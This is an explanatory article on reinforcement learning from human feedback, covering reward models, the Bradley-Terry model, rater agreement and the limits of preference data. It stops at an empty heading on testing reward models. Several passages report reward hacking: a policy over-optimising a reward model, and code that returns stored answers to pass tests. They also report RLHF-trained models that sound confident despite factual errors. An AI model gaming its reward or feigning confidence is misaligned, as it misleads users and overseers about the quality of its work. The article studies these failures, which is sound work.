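# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Text and Code: How Preference Training Works and Where It Fails

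## What preference-based training is and why it is used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a generative model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF is one kind of preference-based training, which also includes methods that train the generative model directly on the comparisons. Developers use these methods for qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful, an explanation is clear, or code is easy for others to read.

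### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given the tokens so far it gives every possible next token a probability. To write, it draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way, so an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

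$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a robot, the situation is a set of sensor readings, the action is a motor command, and one attempt at a task may take thousands of commands. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is much simpler, because the prompt is the situation and the entire output is a single action. One prompt and one output make a complete episode, which receives a single reward. If a 300-word answer contains one false sentence that lowers its reward, the reward does not indicate which sentence was false.

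The model's abilities come mostly from pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. Formally, they minimise the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, sets out the derivation. The resulting model is good at continuing text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, an online gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further from the same base, also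 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning closes much of that gap. It uses the same loss function as pretraining but trains the model to imitate good example answers to prompts. The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the example's own token. If an example answer about economics contains the word "wages", shifting some probability from "wages" to "pay" raises the loss as much as shifting the same amount to "bananas". The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless substitution from a bad one. The training data also contains no bad answers marked as bad.

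Liu and colleagues add three more complaints. Good example answers are expensive. A fixed set of them also becomes outdated as users' wishes change, though this seems a weak argument for RLHF, since a fixed set of comparisons becomes outdated too. The most important complaint is that qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate.

### Judging without a formula

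Training adjusts a model to raise or lower a number. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a formula can compute that number because the data contains the correct next token. No such formula exists for helpfulness, though researchers had tried substitutes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) lists earlier systems that used BLEU or ROUGE as the reward for translation and summarisation. Both measure how much an output's wording overlaps with a human-written reference, so an excellent summary that uses different words can score badly. Similarly, if a developer rewarded code for short lines and plenty of comments, a model trained hard on that reward would produce both, whether or not the code was helpful.

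The same difficulty arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor data, and a simple function that roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted. The paper aims to handle tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

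People can often recognize the better of two outputs even when they have no formula for quality. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", this question has no correct answer, but a reader can still pick a poem. Picking is also easier than scoring. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

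Choosing between two answers is also easier than writing one. Someone who could not write a good explanation of inflation may still be able to say which of two is clearer. Lambert bases much of the case for comparisons on this intuition, as do Liu and colleagues, but neither offers measurements to support it. The intuition is weakest when a wrong answer looks right, such as a tidy function that fails on an empty list.

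Supervised fine-tuning works because the loss on each token changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each one. A person's verdict on a finished text cannot be differentiated in this way. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by sampling outputs, assigning each a reward and raising the probability of those that did well, none of which requires differentiating the reward itself. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives this as a reason for using reinforcement learning on language models.

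### The loop, once through

Lambert uses two prompts as examples. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best option given up. The other asks for a Python function, `fib(n)`, that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Preference training starts from a model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Developers freeze a copy of this model, called the reference model, and train the original.

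First, the model produces several outputs for each prompt. The outputs differ because the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. For example, one explanation of opportunity cost might give only a textbook definition, while another adds the example of a student who gives up an hour's wages to study for an hour. One version of `fib` might call itself, returning `fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)` for any n above 1, while another uses a loop that keeps track of the last two numbers.

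Raters then compare the outputs. For the economics prompt, a rater picks the explanation with the student in it. The code choice is less obvious. The recursive version mirrors the mathematical definition, and some people find it easier to read, but it needs more than 331 million calls to compute `fib(40)`, while the loop needs about forty steps. Suppose the rater picks the loop. In both cases, as Lambert points out, the chosen output is only better than the alternatives, and sometimes every output on offer is wrong.

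Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected. Using a reward model reduces the amount of human judgement needed. Christiano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could judge. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy produced two million outputs during training, while people made 60,000 judgements for the summarisation tasks and as few as 5,000 for matching a style of writing.

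Once the reward model is in place, training can continue for a while without raters. The language model writes outputs in response to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Explanations with a worked case become more common, as do loops in place of recursive functions, even for prompts that no rater ever saw. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the reference model. The reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited range of outputs, so without the penalty the language model would find outputs that score well for bad reasons.

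As training proceeds, the model's writing diverges from the outputs the raters judged, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. So developers sample new outputs, collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues collected judgements continuously, they refitted theirs 19 times during a run. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) collected comparisons in larger batches, using summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and baselines. Some projects collect comparisons only once because it is simpler and cheaper.

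### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need preference-based training. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short script can extract the final answer and compare it with 77. For `fib(n)`, a script can run the function and test that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise, though some setups give a fraction for partial success. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name Lambert and colleagues coined in their work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024. They had meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but a coding problem can have many correct solutions, with no single true answer to match.

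Lambert's examples show that preferences can matter for code as well as prose, even though code, like mathematics, is suited to verifiable rewards. Both versions of `fib` above pass all three tests and earn the same reward, so the tests don't show which one a colleague would rather maintain. A timed test on a larger input would distinguish their speed, but not their readability.

| Prompt | What a program can check | What needs someone's judgement |
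|---|---|---|
| Add up the primes below 20 | Whether the answer is 77 | Whether the working is easy to follow |
| Write `fib(n)` | Results on chosen inputs, running time | Naming, structure, ease of maintenance |
| Write a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g" | First letters | Whether the poem is any good |
| Explain opportunity cost | Very little | Clarity, accuracy, completeness |
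| Help someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow | Next to nothing | Warmth, tone, whether the advice is usable |

Where a check exists, it takes almost no compute to run, gives the same result every time, and is harder to fool than a reward model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models (models that write out long chains of working before they answer) have dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, partly because over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, is less of a problem there. He calls models robust to over-optimisation in these domains, but that claim is too strong when the tests cover few cases. A function that returned stored answers for 0, 1 and 10 would pass the three tests above but be useless for any other input.

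Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. They can add a reward model's score to the result of a check, or use the check to create comparisons by pairing an answer that passes with one that fails and marking the passing answer as preferred.

### Origins

Researchers were learning rewards from human reactions before they applied the idea to language models. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions as it learned. The modern form dates from June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, training them to continue stories and summarise articles. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it mainly to summarise Reddit posts. In March 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an assistant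 that follows instructions of all kinds. The training had three steps: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, treats these steps as canonical. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight changes in data collection.

Through 2023, many people thought supervised fine-tuning was enough. *LIMA* argued that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, so a small set of examples can teach it the right format for answers. Lambert firmly rejects this view. Part of his case is that models learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but this is evidence for verifiable rewards and leaves open how much preference comparisons contribute. He also makes a point more directly related to preferences, that a few thousand examples can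 raise a model's scores on chat evaluations, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead. Money also contributed to the scepticism, since open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

### The method in late 2026

Developers now use "post-training" to mean everything they do to a model after pretraining. In a talk at Cornell University on 20 November 2026, Lambert divided it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 29 November 2026 version of his book describes what each is for. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. Preference training shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning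 with verifiable rewards improves performance where a program can check the answer.

RLHF was the main part of InstructGPT's training, but the balance between training methods has changed a lot since then. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, used large-scale training on verifiable problems in the middle of the process, then preference reward models and further verifiable rewards at the end to refine the result. In 2026 several developers, starting with Xiaomi with MiMo-V2-Flash, moved to training a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to match the specialists on outputs that the final model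 generates. Kimi K3 used nine specialists; Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. There is no agreed method, and the leading companies do not publish theirs in full.

Lambert shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The estimates do not separate preference training from the rest of post-training, so they do not show whether RLHF grew. Long tasks with tools probably account for most of the rise. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes, while the median instruction-following attempt took two.

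Language models are also an alternative to human judges for tasks that no program can check. According to the talk, modern training relies heavily on these AI graders, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

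## What people are asked to judge, and how well they agree

### Forms of feedback

In RLHF, people usually choose between two outputs. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen one is. The interface for Anthropic's early assistant used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one output to strongly preferring the other. An even number of points rules out a tie, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so raters provide more data each time they read a prompt.

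On a rating scale, people score a single output, for example from 1 to 7. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a two-point rating that developers can show to ordinary users. Ratings can show that two outputs are both poor, but people use the numbers differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotionally expressive text, three raters using the same scale averaged 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Their agreement was 0.014 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices for aesthetic judgements. The share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across people. Pairwise choices matched the group's consensus somewhat better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

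Raters can also write as well as choose. Anthropic let some of them edit a reply, then recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. For HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to choose one of six strengths of preference, or "neither response is valid", and to explain their answer in 10 to 50 words. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, found that the choices alone carry most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference in this dataset. This is nearly true by construction, since the combined preference is itself a choice. The comments were more useful for explaining why raters disagreed.

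### Who judges, and by what instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

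OpenAI's instructions asked raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output has to reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. Raters put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explained that using the second order in training would have required hard decisions about when the model should refuse a request.

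Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though the instructions included worked examples and a warning about invented websites and statistics. Each worker held a conversation with the assistant and chose between two replies at every turn. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep based on the quality of their writing and didn't check how well they judged replies. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply.

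Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. OpenAI's contractors often judged answers to customers' prompts and had to infer what the customers meant.

HelpSteer3-Preference is larger and more tightly specified. It has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each pair. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but could not use language models. The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, clarity, length, and complexity of language. Raters should use length only to break ties, in favour of the shorter output. They should also weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. For example, an answer that correctly names Spain as the winner of Euro 2024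 but gives the wrong date and city is better than one that names England but gives the right date and city.

Raters' choices depend on more than their instructions. Raters from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while those from another, Translated, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained their raters differently or that Translated's prompts were easier. If training is the reason, the recorded strength of a preference depends partly on which vendor collected it.

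### The qualities sought in text

Six qualities cover most of what these instructions ask for. The table's pairs for helpfulness and honesty are adapted from Anthropic's examples, and the rest are invented.

| Quality and prompt | Weaker output | Better output | What a rater has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness:** "How do we introduce a new dog to our cat?" | "They sound really cute! Can you describe them?" | "Introduce them slowly, and give each a safe space." | Can check that it answers the question; has to guess whether it would help this user |
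| **Harmlessness:** "Make my complaint to the landlord stronger." | Adds an insult about the landlord's nationality | Lists the faults and sets a deadline for repairs | Can check for insults and threats; has to guess at later harm |
| **Honesty:** "What does a flight from Dallas to Atlanta cost?" | "$317 on October 8th", with no access to prices | "I can't see live prices, but expect a few hundred dollars." | Can check, given time and sources |
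| **Tone:** "I'm panicking about tomorrow's presentation." | "Presentations are a routine part of working life." | "That's a horrible feeling. Shall we go over your first minute?" | Mostly feeling |
| **Clarity:** "What is inflation?" | "A sustained increase in the general price level." | "Prices keep rising, so the same £10 buys less each year." | Knows whether it was clear to them, but not whether a beginner would follow |
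| **Creativity:** "Write the first line of a story about a lighthouse." | "The old lighthouse stood proudly on the cliff." | "The keeper had been dead a week before any ship noticed." | Feeling |

Even qualities that seem checkable had to be defined more narrowly. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It then asked more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Ouyang and colleagues also measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because honesty depends on what the model believes, which nobody could observe.

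The reasons raters wrote in HelpSteer3-Preference give some idea of what they weigh. About 49% contain words related to correctness, and about as many contain words related to clarity and relevance. About 31% mention length or detail, which is a lot for a criterion that the guidelines say should only break ties. These raters may still have followed the guidelines, because the word list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which can also be praise for completeness.

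### How often raters agree

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group, without screening them, to test whether the results held for other people. Those raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Two people tossing coins over a pair of outputs would agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

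$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With 73% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which gives a kappa of 0.26 by the same calculation.

Recent agreement rates among experts are similar to InstructGPT's. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Kappa was highest for law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). This fits the idea that raters agree more when they can check the answer instead of relying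 on feeling.

Results for other raters vary a lot. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific assessed 900 replies from AI assistants. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale that corrects for chance. But human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Agreement depends a lot on how different the two outputs are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weak baseline and the other from a person, but only about 65% when both came from the same model. RLHF needs many comparisons between outputs from the same model.

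HelpSteer3-Preference reports a far higher weighted kappa, 0.89, but Wang and colleagues computed it after filtering. They kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first output. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3 and drops both ratings that favoured the first output. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement in the filtered dataset and is a poor guide to how often people agree.

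Creative writing shows the widest gap between how well experts agree with one another and how well other readers do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and AI models write passages in the style of 50 well-known authors for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The judges were 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. On passages from models that had only been prompted, kappa among the trained readers was 0.58 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.41 for quality. Among general readers it was 0.10 and 0.08.

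The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages on quality, while the general readers favoured the AI's, so a developer could get opposite training signals by changing whom it hired. However, the trained readers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have recognised and rewarded a style that writing programmes teach. The models date from 2024, so the result is better evidence about readers than about what AI can write now.

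Experts can agree well on subjective qualities. Pairs of writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.71 when scoring AI-written texts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support replies and reached 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, but only 0.40 on endorsing. With 60 replies these numbers are rough, and the value for endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

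### Mistakes and differences of taste

When two raters disagree, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Discussion can help tell these apart. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time when working separately, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement probably came from mistakes, although people also defer to each other when they talk.

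Another test is to ask the same person twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found repeated items in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers examined 44 such reversals and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 and had made one up on the spot in 14. The scores differed by at least 15 points in all 44 cases, so these proportions apply only to inconsistent scores, not to human feedback as a whole. The researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

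Raters' mistakes may not cancel out. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful prompts were, the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless raters may be too lenient, but the link between consistency and higher scores could be partly an artefact of the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent.

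Consistent raters can still disagree because they read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Clearer instructions could remove that kind of disagreement.

Some differences would remain even then. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark replies as acceptable or not. Three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts more than one reply won a majority. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Making people choose one answer would hide the other. The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would have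 produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons, many of which appeal to local or practical considerations, are better evidence of real differences in viewpoint.

Ideally, developers would correct mistakes and keep differences of taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) attempts this by removing logically inconsistent labels and modelling the remaining disagreement. The filter in HelpSteer3-Preference removes outlying judgements whatever their cause.

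### What a single score leaves out

Raters can also agree and all miss the same thing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an overall quality score reflects the errors in an output. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A different group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

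Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, as did misrepresenting information in the prompt. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

The error checks also had problems. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Raters' poor overall impression of an output seems to have influenced how they answered the individual checks.

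In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and crowdworkers checked 1,500 new outputs. The researchers also carefully checked a subset of 300 for each kind of error. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Style of output | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
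|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers noticed the fewest factual errors in assertive outputs, which contained the most. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a fixed £0.60 per pair, so every search lowered their hourly pay. The researchers' own checks are also imperfect because they knew what they were testing, but that doesn't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

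Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68), so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Anthropic had seen something similar in 2022, when its crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, despite the warnings.

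Asking people to check for specific errors before they give an overall score may help, because people who did so let those errors affect the score more. In OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT, labelers already answered questions about each output before ranking the outputs.

### How little of the data is public

Outsiders can study these problems only in the few datasets that developers release. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. This is partly because the data is expensive and partly because vendors' standard terms often forbid publishing it.

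Without the individual judgements, nobody outside a company can calculate how often its raters agreed, see whose judgements it filtered out, or tell whether a model's confident tone comes from the raters' choices or from a later stage of training. Most published datasets can't be used to repeat the test that Ghafouri and colleagues ran on PRISM, because they don't include two judgements of the same output by the same person.

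HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest recent preference datasets, contains outputs from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Its raters had to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so it has almost no data on how people judge harmlessness.

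## How comparisons become a reward model

A comparison records which of two outputs a rater chose, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. Developers usually convert these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Lambert writes each strength as $e^r$, where the score $r$ can be any number:

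$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first to the second. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the explanation of opportunity cost that includes the student, and 0.2 to the bare definition. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the explanation with the student 73% of the time.

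Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picks the student, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picks the bare definition. Training raises the chosen output's score and lowers the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the output the rater didn't choose. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so choices the model gave a low probability change it most.

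The loss also penalises overconfidence. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the student, a score difference of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, about as low as it can go. A difference of 3 raises the average to 0.86, because the loss is 3.05 for each of the 27 raters who disagreed. A well-fitted score difference therefore reflects how divided the raters were, even though each rater only made a choice.

### A language model that outputs one number

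The last layer of a language model turns a long list of numbers, computed from the text so far, into next-token probabilities. A reward model replaces that layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the list. The list has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, according to Liu and colleagues. If the lists stayed fixed during training, finding the weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' lists in each comparison. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the lists change too.

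Developers use the reward model's score at the last token, usually a special end-of-text marker, because only then has the model processed the whole prompt and output. The network also computes a score at every earlier token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards these in both training and use.

Reward models overfit easily. When raters rank nine outputs, each output appears in eight comparisons, so the reward model trains on the same text repeatedly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead processed all the comparisons from each ranking together.

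### What a score means

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 1, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. Raters also never compare an explanation of opportunity cost with a version of `fib`, so the data doesn't set a common zero point for the two prompts. An explanation that scores 1.2 isn't necessarily better than code that scores 0.8. A high score may also mean only that a response was better than other bad responses to the same prompt.

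Scoring all outputs on one scale also forces the predicted preferences to be consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair differs by 1 in score. A and C then differ by 2, so the model has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single careful rater is unlikely to produce such a cycle, but a group of raters who want different things can.

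### One score for raters who disagree

The reward model's training data includes the prompt and the outputs, but usually not who chose between them or what that person was looking for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when it is missing, standard training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others.

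Suppose 100 raters compare three explanations of opportunity cost, comparing each pair equally often. Sixty raters want as few words as possible. The other forty want an example and as little else as possible.

| Output | Rank for the 60 | Rank for the 40 | Share of comparisons won | Average share | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: definition | 1st | 3rd | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
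| B: definition and example | 2nd | 1st | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C: definition, example and a page of history | 3rd | 2nd | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest score. The scores that minimise the loss above predict that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A. Output C causes this error, because without it the scores would correctly predict that 60% choose A. The ranking of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs the developers included in the comparisons.

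Raters can also exploit this rule. If the sixty pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Borda count is known to give voters this incentive to misreport, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters whose choices train a model have it too.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. The paper gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. Suppose including the information is 10 points better for 20% of users and 1 point worse for the rest. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but responses that include the information lose 80% of comparisons. The paper proves that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however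 many there are.

This doesn't make Borda count a bad rule in general. According to the paper, giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When raters' deviations are only random noise of the same kind for every output, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. The proof of the Borda result also assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a way to predict a particular reward model's behavior.

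Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the problem in real data using Anthropic's public comparisons, which mix judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, but its judgements of helpfulness were no better than chance. One trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both preferred it 25.1% of the time.

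To address this, the researchers predicted a range of scores for each output instead of a single one. They then judged each output by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises outputs that one group would like and another would hate. The better version of this method cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores.

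### Testing a reward model

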